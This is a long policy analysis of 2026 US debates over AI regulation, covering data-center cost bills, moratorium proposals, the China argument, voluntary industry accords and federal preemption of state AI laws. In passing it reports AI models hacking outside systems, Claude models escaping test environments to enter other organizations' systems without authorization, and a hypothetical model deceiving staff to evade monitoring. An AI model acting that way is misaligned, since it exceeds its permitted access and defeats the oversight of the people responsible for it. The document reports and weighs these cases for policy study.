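Congress has since passed a binding rule in a bill meant mainly to speed up construction. Heinrich and Lee wrote the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, or BAAJA, with Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat. The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19, with Schumer in favor. The House passed it 249–176 on December 1, sending it to Trump, according to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). The White House celebrated the result in *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026), so a veto looks unlikely.

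BAAJA directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. Edwards cites an estimate from the office of Heinrich, one of the bill's authors, that data centers could contribute about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under current policy. The estimate is based on a consultancy's report and depends on how much companies build.

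In the example, a rule like this could remove the $60 increase but not the $100 increase from the capacity market. The Columbia analysis that Jones quotes identifies the same gap. BAAJA's cost rules don't cover wholesale prices for capacity or electricity. In markets like the mid-Atlantic's, those prices are one of the main ways data centers raise household bills.

BAAJA also shows how different the two aims can be. It sets one-year and two-year deadlines for environmental reviews, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) calls it a major boost for the AI boom. A senator could protect households and speed up AI development with the same vote.

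Van Hollen's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Power for the People Act of 2026* (2026), does more about supply. It covers data centers that need more than 50 megawatts and would give FERC 180 days to write a rule requiring grid operators to put new ones in a separate queue. Data centers would be eligible to move up if they met labor standards, had clean backup power, and either brought enough new low-carbon power for their own needs or cut their use when the grid was short. An operator could delay or refuse a connection that would make electricity less affordable or less reliable for everyone else. Such a queue could hold down capacity prices.

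The bill would also charge each data center for local transmission upgrades needed only because of that data center. States would have to consider minimum charges based on the peak demand a company requested, longer contracts, and larger deposits. These would guard against the $700 outcome, in which a data center never opens or soon leaves. But states could decline to adopt them, so this part of Van Hollen's bill has the same weakness as the bill Schumer called toothless.

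Two other bills set simpler rules. The GRID Savings Act would require data centers that need at least 150 megawatts to cover the grid costs they cause, according to *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal's GRID Act would keep new data centers of 20 megawatts or more off the grid and give existing ones ten years to leave it. That would protect households from new costs, but when an existing data center left, households could lose its contribution to plants and lines that the utility still had to pay for.

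**Environmental conditions.** Moving data centers off the grid can also worsen the air around them. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, drew complaints in the Memphis area for running gas turbines at its data centers before seeking air-pollution permits. The GRID Act could lead more companies to install turbines.

Pallone wants pollution rules and siting standards as well as ratepayer protection, though in July he was still collecting information from companies before writing a bill. At a hearing on the Water Cost Accountability Act, he accused Republican leaders of minimizing concerns about air and water, according to House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Republicans for Weak Response to Data Centers Crisis* (2026). The Environmental Protection Agency, by contrast, has proposed letting data centers begin construction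 before they have permits.

**The data-center moratorium.** Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would stop construction and upgrades at once, including work already under way. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any data center that develops or runs AI models "at scale," a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Work could resume only after Congress had passed laws that did all of the following:

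- The federal government would review AI products and approve them before release.
- Workers would share in the gains from AI, and policies would prevent AI from displacing them from their jobs.
- New data centers would not raise anyone's utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They would receive no subsidies, would create union jobs, and would need the consent of the communities they affected.
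- One of the laws would expressly end the moratorium.

Schiff's licensing bill, the MONITOR Act, might partly meet the first condition. Nothing now before Congress comes close to preventing job losses from AI, and economists don't agree on how a law could do it. The last condition matters most in practice. Today, companies can keep building if Congress does nothing. Under the moratorium, they couldn't build until both chambers and the president agreed on a new law, so the industry, rather than its opponents, would need 60 votes in the Senate.

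It is harder to judge how much the moratorium would slow AI. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centers, and better methods would let them do more with the same chips. The ban on upgrades would make it harder to replace old chips with faster ones, so the effect would probably grow with time. Inspectors could easily check compliance, because a company can't hide a large construction site. But a pause would do nothing about a dangerous model that a company had already built, a problem the testing bills address directly.

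### What Democratic leaders want

Schumer has gone no further than calling for ratepayer protection. Siegel reports that Schumer told union leaders in July that Senate Democrats wanted data centers to pay their share of costs and benefit the places around them, but added, "we have not said, 'Don't build data centers.'" His September demand for mandatory payments and his November vote for BAAJA both fit that position.

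Pallone goes further, although he has softened his stance since the June speech. A month later he told Siegel that he would first try for federal guardrails and that, if Congress couldn't agree, "the possibility of a moratorium out there is certainly real." As committee chair, he could use that threat to make companies accept rules they would otherwise fight. The threat would work better if his party supported him, but Jeffries has not endorsed a moratorium, and Castor, a senior Democrat on Pallone's own committee, said, "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now.'"

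Local resistance gives him some support. Voters backed restrictions in 40 of the 41 data-center measures on November ballots. But people who vote to keep a data center out of their town don't necessarily want to stop construction everywhere.

### Whether building would move abroad

Opponents expect companies that can't build in one place to build in another. Gioino argues that local moratoriums may have little overall effect because projects can move to more welcoming communities. A national moratorium would prevent that, but companies could still build abroad. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a pause would be a "surrender flag" to China.

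The moratorium's sponsors anticipated this. Their bill would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers in any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to cover jobs and the sharing of wealth as well as safety, so few countries would qualify soon, and the ban would apply to both allies and rivals. It could slow construction in many places, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. But factories in Taiwan make many of those chips, so the ban's effect would depend on how far American law applies to goods made overseas, and it couldn't stop China from using chips it designs and makes itself.

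Ratepayer protection is much less likely to push companies abroad. Chips account for much of the cost of an AI data center, so a company would seldom leave the country just to avoid paying for a transmission line.

### Whether growth would suffer

Data centers bring investment, tax revenue and construction work, and a national moratorium would halt most of that. Its sponsors can reply that the pause is temporary and that growth is worth less to workers if AI then takes their jobs. But their conditions for ending the pause are so broad that it could last for years, and pipefitters would lose work immediately in return for protections that Congress might never pass.

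The growth objection is weaker against rules that make data centers pay their full costs. In testimony to Congress reported by Roll Call, Marsden Hanna, Google's head of energy and sustainability policy, said, "At Google we pay our way." Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Davidson and Portuondo that the industry was "fully committed to paying the full costs of service." A company that already does this would lose little under a law that required it. If the Cornell estimate is roughly right, many companies don't pay their full costs, and some of the growth that opponents want to protect depends on other customers' money. The law would mainly stop projects that could go ahead only with that money.

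### Whether the states should decide

State and local governments decide where most data centers go, and state regulators set household electricity rates. New York froze permits for the largest new data centers for up to a year, and Texas halted new grid connections until it completes an audit. The governors of New Jersey and Virginia have announced stricter rules. A single federal standard could suit some states badly, since one state may have spare power while its neighbor has a shortage.

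Pallone replies that most states "don't have anything on the books." The federal bills also leave many decisions to the states. The Ratepayer Protection Act only requires states to consider a rule, and Van Hollen's bill does the same for retail rates. The mandatory provisions in his bill rely on FERC's existing responsibility for interstate transmission and grid reliability. A data-center moratorium would intrude much further on state and local authority, because it would block construction even where a state or town wanted it.

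The better argument for federal action is that the costs cross state lines. Regulators in New Jersey can decide how their utilities divide the cost of a new power line, but they can't stop data centers in Virginia from raising the capacity price that customers in both states pay.

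## The case against binding federal rules

Most opponents of binding rules accept that AI carries some risk, but argue that a law would do more harm than good or add little to what companies and federal agencies can already do. Speaker Johnson and President Trump were the opponents best placed to stop a law in 2026, and each has endorsed some kind of safeguard.

### Johnson's September statement

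On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. Johnson was already facing calls to bring the House back from recess. On September 13 he told CNN that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium," and told NBC that he would recall members for a vote "if we had a solution," as Phifer reported in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (2026).

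Johnson made his best-known remarks on September 15, and Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports them at length. He rejected a moratorium and left the pace of development to the companies. He also said, "I think you need independent auditors," and wanted transparency from developers. He thought the United States and China needed to make commitments to each other, but he rejected an international agency to regulate AI.

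Those remarks rule out a moratorium but leave open whether the law should require the auditors. Johnson came closer to answering that on September 29, when he told CNBC of guardrails, "I hope it's voluntary," according to Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are 'Voluntary'* (2026). After the White House meeting that day, he promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). So Johnson and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act agree that developers need outside auditors, but disagree about whether a developer may refuse one and what should happen when an auditor finds a danger.

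### Trump's remarks from September to November

Ingham's *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (2026) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown on September 13 but said guardrails were possible. A day later he called the issue a "hoax," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) describes this as a response to Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who had all called for more government oversight. At the end of the month Trump signed the voluntary accord with the companies and called it "morally binding."

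In early November, after his party had lost both chambers, Trump told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails." Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that he was open to working with Democrats on them but didn't want regulation to leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. On November 19, he told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said, "we oppose any form of robust regulation," and added, "we won't allow that to happen," according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

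Trump's view may have changed less than his tone during this apparent softening and retreat. The day before he used the word "hoax," he had already refused to slow down while showing some tolerance for guardrails.

The two November remarks are consistent if "guardrails" means safeguards that companies adopt by choice and "robust regulation" means any rule a court can enforce. They are also consistent if he would sign a law requiring audits but veto one that let officials block a release. He hasn't defined either term. He was speaking to foreign leaders in Shenzhen, so he may partly have meant international rules. He also doesn't seem to object to every rule that costs AI companies money, since the White House celebrated BAAJA, which makes large data centers pay for grid upgrades.

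### The lead over China

This is the argument that Johnson and Trump make most often, and it has four premises:

- The United States leads China in AI, but could lose that lead.
- Binding rules would slow American developers.
- China would not slow down to match.
- The leading country gains military and economic power, so losing the lead would be worse than the dangers the rules would reduce.

Some Democrats accept much of this. In February, Representative Sam Liccardo of California wrote in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (Liccardo, 2026) that no amount of regulation would stop AI development and that slowing innovation would let China write "the rules for the next century." Adam Kovacevich, who runs the center-left technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told NPR that the Chinese government sees the race as existential and that the United States isn't treating it as seriously.

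How far a rule would set American developers back depends on what it slows. Suppose they are six months ahead (an invented figure). Warner's bill would give the NSA a model at least 21 days before its release. At worst, every American release would come three weeks later, and the lead in released models would shrink to a little over five months. The loss wouldn't grow with each release, because developers could work on the next model while the NSA tested the current one.

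A limit on the pace of development, by contrast, could let China catch up. If American progress fell to half speed while China continued at the old American pace, that would take a year. A long moratorium would be worse, and the SAFE AI Act's power to limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities could have a similar effect if officials used it heavily. The China argument is therefore strong against a moratorium, which is what Johnson was discussing, but much weaker against testing, audits and incident reports. Trump's claim that the United States is ahead "by a lot" weakens it further, since a short delay would not erase a large lead.

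Trump also told CBS that China had no such restrictions, but China has required security assessments for many public generative AI services since August 2023. Those rules show that a country can regulate AI and still compete, though they are largely about controlling political content and so don't show that Beijing would accept limits on dangerous capabilities.

Whether China would match American limits depends partly on whether anyone asks it to. Altman wanted the government's help with international coordination. But in early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The administration has preferred to protect the American lead with export controls. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule that would require licenses to send advanced American AI chips to data-center customers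 in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips remotely. If such controls work, they also give the United States more time for safety testing.

Liccardo argued against Sanders's proposed data-center moratorium, but he still wanted Congress to pass laws that would fund worker training and speed up permits on terms that protected ratepayers. Kovacevich would regulate AI largely at the federal level. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, told Fox News that she saw no conflict between guardrails and staying ahead of China (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026).

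### Whether developers can police themselves

Johnson called Congress "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology. The argument is that a law is unnecessary because developers know more than Congress, can act faster, and have a motive to be safe. A company can stop a training run today, and it needs to reassure its investors and customers.

Under the September accord, companies would monitor their models during training and use, and an internal team would check that the controls worked. An outside auditor would check the controls again. An independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

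A company that slows AI development alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that don't. Phifer reported that by September 13 the four biggest AI labs had endorsed slowing development, so each may have been willing to slow if the others did. But competitors that agree to hold back their products risk violating antitrust law. A voluntary pact also has no penalty for the first company to break it, whereas a law could bind them all at once.

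The companies' record only partly supports letting them police themselves. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions," which would be a costly restraint. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that on the day of the accord the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. An auditor would help only if executives acted on the findings, and the accord gives no outsider the power to make them do so.

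Investors may also do less to guard against AI's risks than Johnson expects. Basu noted that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so they have limited reason to care about a disaster that mostly harms other people.

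Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, suggested a compromise. He told Roll Call that the industry should first undertake "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself and what consequences companies should face for breaking its rules. Congress could then codify some of them. His version is more persuasive than Johnson's because it draws on the developers' knowledge without relying on their goodwill forever.

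### What the companies have asked for

Amodei's and Altman's companies have both proposed federal rules of their own rather than telling Congress that they can manage alone. Amodei warned in his essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and that without guardrails the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Altman agreed that slowing down would be worth it. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start."

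The AI companies don't agree on what a law should require, and NPR describes OpenAI and Anthropic as often at odds on the subject. Johnson cited this disagreement as a reason for caution. It isn't a very good reason, since Congress often regulates industries whose members disagree, and waiting for unanimity would let any one company block a law.

Political spending can also conflict with public requests for regulation. The Associated Press listed Musk among those wanting more oversight, but he spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to elect more Republicans, according to NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026). He may have had other reasons for the spending, but it made a law harder to pass.

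### Rules that go out of date or favor large firms

A House task force that Speaker Mike Johnson set up in February 2024 worked for almost a year on AI principles and possible legislation, and a Senate group published 31 pages of principles in May 2024. Johnson said in *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026) that much of this is now obsolete because the leading labs have moved so far ahead. If AI changes within months and Congress takes years to amend a law, a detailed rule will soon burden harmless systems or miss dangerous ones.

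Congress can reduce this problem by writing the goal into law and leaving the technical details to an agency. Warner's bill does so with a federal board that would update the tests. The July FRONTIER Act is more exposed to the problem because regulators could raise its computing threshold but not lower it.

Delegation has limits as well. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so Congress has to spell out the agency's powers fairly clearly. Writing regulations also takes time. With an 18-month wait like the SAFE AI Act's, most of the rules would first apply to models that did not exist when Congress voted. Johnson's objection supports shortening such delays and requiring regular updates, but it is a weak argument for having no rules, because the dangers change just as quickly without them.

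A related worry is that regulation protects the largest companies from competition. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue pays 0.2% of it, while one with $100 million pays 20%. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get rules that suited it.

The July FRONTIER Act limits this effect by requiring annual audits only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For a company with $100 million in revenue that just met the threshold, the $20 million would be about 6% of its yearly AI spending. That is a real burden but probably not enough to drive the company out of the market, and a start-up training smaller models would owe nothing. Large firms could still gain by shaping the tests to fit their own methods. But the voluntary approach has the same flaw, since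 the accord's six signatories are all large companies and agreed to meet regularly to set AI safety standards.

### What existing law already reaches

Trump wrote in September, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" The argument is that most harms from AI are familiar ones, such as fraud, hacking and defective products, and that the law already forbids or compensates for many of them, whatever tool someone used. New rules would therefore mostly duplicate old ones. Existing law might even give the accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, which could include a company that promised outside audits and then skipped them.

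Existing law works well when a person misuses AI and less well when a model acts by itself. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization. If an agent breaks into a system while doing an unrelated task, prosecutors may find that nobody intended it. Negligence suits have a similar weakness, and most of these laws apply only after the damage is done.

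Trump said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The Associated Press notes that the Pentagon tried to label the company's models a security risk, and that one of its more advanced models was under a temporary ban. These episodes suggest that the government can act against a developer without a new law. But they also show that when the government relies on the president's discretion, a developer can't know in advance what standard it has to meet.

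The government's testing program has a similar weakness. In June Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House wouldn't say whether it would publish the framework, shortly before briefing companies on it. Hawley told Roll Call he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally and wanted to "firm it up." Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would go further by requiring a "kill switch" in powerful models and letting the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

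### The fall in technology shares

Opponents who say regulation would be expensive can point to the stock market. On November 5, two days after the election, the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.5%. It was the worst day since April 2025, according to Mollman (2026) in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*. NPR put the loss in market value at more than $2 trillion and attributed it to fears that a Democratic Congress would crack down on AI. Many households own these shares through retirement accounts, so the losses weren't confined to wealthy investors.

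The fall is good evidence that investors thought the election was bad for AI companies, but poor evidence about the cost of safety rules, because investors had several other concerns. Almazora (2026) reported in *Markets plunge* that they feared a slower data-center buildout. Voters had just backed nearly all the ballot measures against data centers, and Texas had elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned on an immediate moratorium on new ones. Investors were also beginning to doubt that the industry's huge spending would pay off, and Musk's companies faced possible scrutiny from Democrats.

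Even if regulation had been the only cause, the size of the fall wouldn't show how much regulation would cost. If investors thought a law would destroy $4 trillion in market value and the election made it 50 percentage points more likely, shares would lose $2 trillion. They would lose the same amount if investors thought the law would destroy $10 trillion and the election made it 20 points more likely.

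Share prices also reflect what owners expect to earn, which isn't the same as the cost to the country. If a law made data centers pay the $24 million that other customers had been covering in the earlier example, the data centers' owners would lose that amount and the other customers would gain it.

The market's recovery makes the fall even harder to interpret. The Nasdaq rose 1.09% the next day, regaining a little under a fifth of its loss. By November 11 it had risen another 1.6% in a day and Wall Street had nearly returned to its level before the sell-off, as Choe reported in *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%* (2026). The market recovered even though Democrats were still about to take over Congress. Revell reported in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026) that analysts also expected spending on AI to stay strong in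 2027.

A smaller fall in share prices on September 14 may be more informative. The Associated Press reported that shares slipped that morning at the prospect of a slower AI buildout, just after Amodei and Altman had called for slower development and while Trump was denouncing the idea. If investors dislike a slowdown no matter who chooses it, companies that slowed down voluntarily, as Johnson says they are free to do, would lose much of the same share value.

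## Whether a federal law should override state AI laws

A federal AI law could set minimum requirements and let states add stricter ones, or it could prohibit states from going further. Congress could also stop states from enforcing their AI laws without replacing them with federal rules, as Republican leaders tried to do in 2025. The dispute over state laws probably contributed more to the deadlock than any other dispute, although it explains the deadlock in 2025 much better than in earlier years or in the autumn of 2026.

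### The state-law moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget reconciliation bill with a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. More than 1,000 AI bills were then moving through state legislatures, according to Tene's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*. Some members had voted for the bill without knowing what was in it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, told reporters afterward that she had missed the provision. She called it "a pause for 10 years in federalism" and threatened to vote against the final bill unless it was removed, the government-technology site MeriTalk reported.

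Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote the Senate version of the provision. Because reconciliation bills are limited in what they can cover, his version tied the moratorium to federal money for expanding broadband. States would have had to choose between the money and their AI laws. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Commerce Committee release from the office of its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, put the amount at risk at $42 billion and listed 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents.

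Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium a top priority, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). But some Republican senators valued their own states' AI rules, and others worried about the broadband grants, Axios (2025) reported. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect state laws on privacy and children's online safety. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, according to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog. She then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 early on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis voting against it.

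The margin exaggerates the opposition. If only Tillis voted to keep the provision, then Cruz voted to remove his own proposal, presumably because he could see that he had lost. The ban also offered no federal rule in exchange, so the vote doesn't show that 99 senators would reject a federal standard that displaced some state laws.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters tried again in the autumn. By November 20, Sacks and Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, were pressing to add preemption to the annual defense authorization, a must-pass bill. They wanted to prevent regulation in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). On November 26 a group of House members opposed both this effort and a planned executive order that would threaten states' federal funding, in a letter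 released by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025).

Scalise conceded on December 2 that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Several Republican lawmakers and governors had fought it alongside Democrats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). Belanger's *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (2025) reported that Thune described the two sides as entrenched but hinted at a compromise that would leave states some authority.

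Trump signed the executive order on December 11 with Cruz beside him, according to Briefly's *Trump Signs Order to Create National AI Policy*. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list could lose part of their remaining broadband money. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

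A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. California can keep enforcing its law unless a court strikes it down, or Congress or an agency using authority from Congress overrides it. The order therefore relied mainly on the threat of lawsuits and lost money. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months after the order that states were increasingly passing AI rules anyway.

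The order also called for a proposal to Congress, which the White House published on March 20, 2026, as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to bar states from regulating AI development at all. States could still enforce general laws that prohibit fraud or protect children and consumers, and would keep control of their own use of AI and of zoning for data centers. The administration opposed creating a federal body to write AI rules. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* points out that these recommendations had no legal force.

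Two days earlier, Blackburn had released a draft bill that broadly matched the White House's priorities, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Less than nine months before, she had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws. This suggests that she opposed the moratorium because of the state laws it would have displaced and how little it offered in return, not because she opposed national rules as such.

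### The narrower versions of 2026

On June 4 Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that later led to the FRONTIER Act. The draft combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

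More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause, according to King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a non-starter. Obernolte and Trahan revised the text for seven weeks and cut the clause back before introducing the bill in July.

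By September Cruz was negotiating a Senate bill with Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill would override state AI laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of some unsafe models. Stan (2026) reports these terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a summary of Reuters' reporting from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Fourteen months earlier, Cruz had backed a ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them. Now he was negotiating over a federal power to block models, which Trump's own proposals didn't include.

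### How much of the deadlock this explains

The deadlock began before Congress came close to passing a moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate group and the House task force that studied AI in 2024 both finished without producing a law on frontier models. Members were still deciding what to regulate while committees competed for jurisdiction over AI.

The dispute over preemption best explains why AI legislation stalled in Congress in 2025. The leaders who controlled the agenda mostly wanted to stop states from regulating AI, and they offered no federal safety rules in return. Democrats had little reason to help, and enough Republicans cared about their own states' laws to deny the leaders a majority.

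Events in 2026 weaken the explanation that preemption alone is holding up a federal law. Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their preemption clause in July, yet by September the Republican chair of Energy and Commerce had said the bill wouldn't advance. In the Senate talks, the main fight was over who would run the safety tests, according to Stan, even though the draft would override state laws. Senators had published no text, so they may not have reached the harder question of preemption. But if it were the only obstacle to a law, it should have been the main one in those talks too.

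Narrowing the clause may also have weakened Republican support. A federal AI law appeals to Republicans who otherwise dislike regulation largely because it would set uniform national rules, so each concession to the states gives them less reason to vote for it.

### What would happen to California's law

The effect of a federal law on California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, would depend largely on the form of preemption. According to Brookings, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan to identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

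If a developer discovers that its model has deceived staff to get around their monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely but not imminent, California's law gives it 15 days to report this. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan had the same deadline, but its definition of a critical safety incident left out this kind of deception, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also banned retaliation against whistleblowers, as California does, but unlike California it did not require developers to tell employees their rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns.

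If the June draft's duties were the federal rule, the three approaches would leave the following in place:

| Duty under California's law | Federal minimum | Full federal ceiling | State-law moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | State and federal duties both apply | Federal duty only | No duty |
| Report the deception by March 16 | State duty remains | No duty | No duty |
| Give staff an anonymous way to report dangers | State duty remains | No duty | No duty |

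Under the federal minimum, the developer would have to duplicate some work, though one safety plan could probably satisfy both governments. Under the ceiling, the developer would still need the plan but would not have to make the report. Under the state-law moratorium, anything the developer published or reported would be voluntary.

The July FRONTIER Act added deception of this kind to its list of reportable incidents, so a ceiling based on that bill would weaken oversight much less. How much a ceiling weakens oversight depends on the federal duties that come with it. The White House's March proposals would bar states from regulating development but would add no federal duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident. Their effect on California's frontier law would be almost the same as that of the state-law moratorium, but with no end date.

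Even a ceiling with strong federal rules can later keep states from responding to new dangers. If one appeared in 2029, California could act on its own under a federal minimum, but under a permanent ceiling it would have to wait for Congress or a federal agency.

### The case for one national standard

In the December order, Trump argued that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. That is a reasonable worry about state laws on everyday uses of AI, such as Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, because they apply to many ordinary businesses. The argument is weaker for laws on frontier models, because those in California and New York, and a bill that Illinois legislators passed in 2026, are closely related and put most of their duties on large developers.

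The state frontier laws differ in places. New York and Illinois would give a developer 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, but a company can satisfy all three laws by meeting the shortest deadline. Contradictory requirements would be far more expensive, and King warns that they could force companies to build separate products for different states or leave some states altogether. The state frontier laws have not yet conflicted in this way, though the chance of a conflict rises as more states legislate.

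Another argument for a federal law is that developers train one model and sell it everywhere, so a strict rule in California can become the rule for people in Ohio, who don't elect California's legislators. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Bloomberg Government opinion article, Obernolte and Trahan similarly argued that the risks cross state lines. Federal agencies also have information that a state attorney general doesn't, such as classified intelligence about biological weapons.

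These are good reasons for Congress to pass a law, but not all of them support a ceiling on state rules. The federal government can use its intelligence to test models whether or not California also requires developers to publish safety plans. A ceiling is justified only if the extra state rules do more harm than good, and there is little evidence of that for frontier models.

### The case for state authority

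States have acted while Congress has not. After the 99–1 vote, Cantwell pointed to state action on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. A state can also try an idea before the whole country depends on it. The June federal draft borrowed much of its structure from the laws in California and New York and the Illinois bill. Newsom signed California's law nearly three months after the Senate removed the moratorium on state laws, so if the moratorium had passed, Congress might have had no working model to copy.

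State enforcement also protects against lapses in federal enforcement. If a federal ceiling gave the Commerce Department sole authority and the department stopped enforcing the law, California couldn't step in. The June draft partly dealt with this by letting state attorneys general sue to stop violations of the federal rules, which would add enforcers while keeping a single national standard.

If Congress leaves AI regulation to the states, they may not be able to do the hardest part. Checking whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes rare expertise and sometimes secret information. California's law has developers write their own safety plans, and few states could hire enough specialists to judge those plans. Residents of states without a frontier AI law would also depend on decisions by California and New York, which could change.

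### Where the current proposals fall

The two House outlines of November 2026, the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, would reportedly preserve stronger state laws, so they would set federal minimums unless the sponsors change this in the final text. Under either plan, California could keep its incident-reporting rule and later tighten it.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would place a narrow limit on state AI laws. It would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. PolicyRisk says the ban covers risk transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, and regulate how businesses and individuals use AI.

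The word "new" suggests that California could keep its current law but not strengthen it. In a statement included in *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the auditing institute AVERI asked the sponsors to make sure that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

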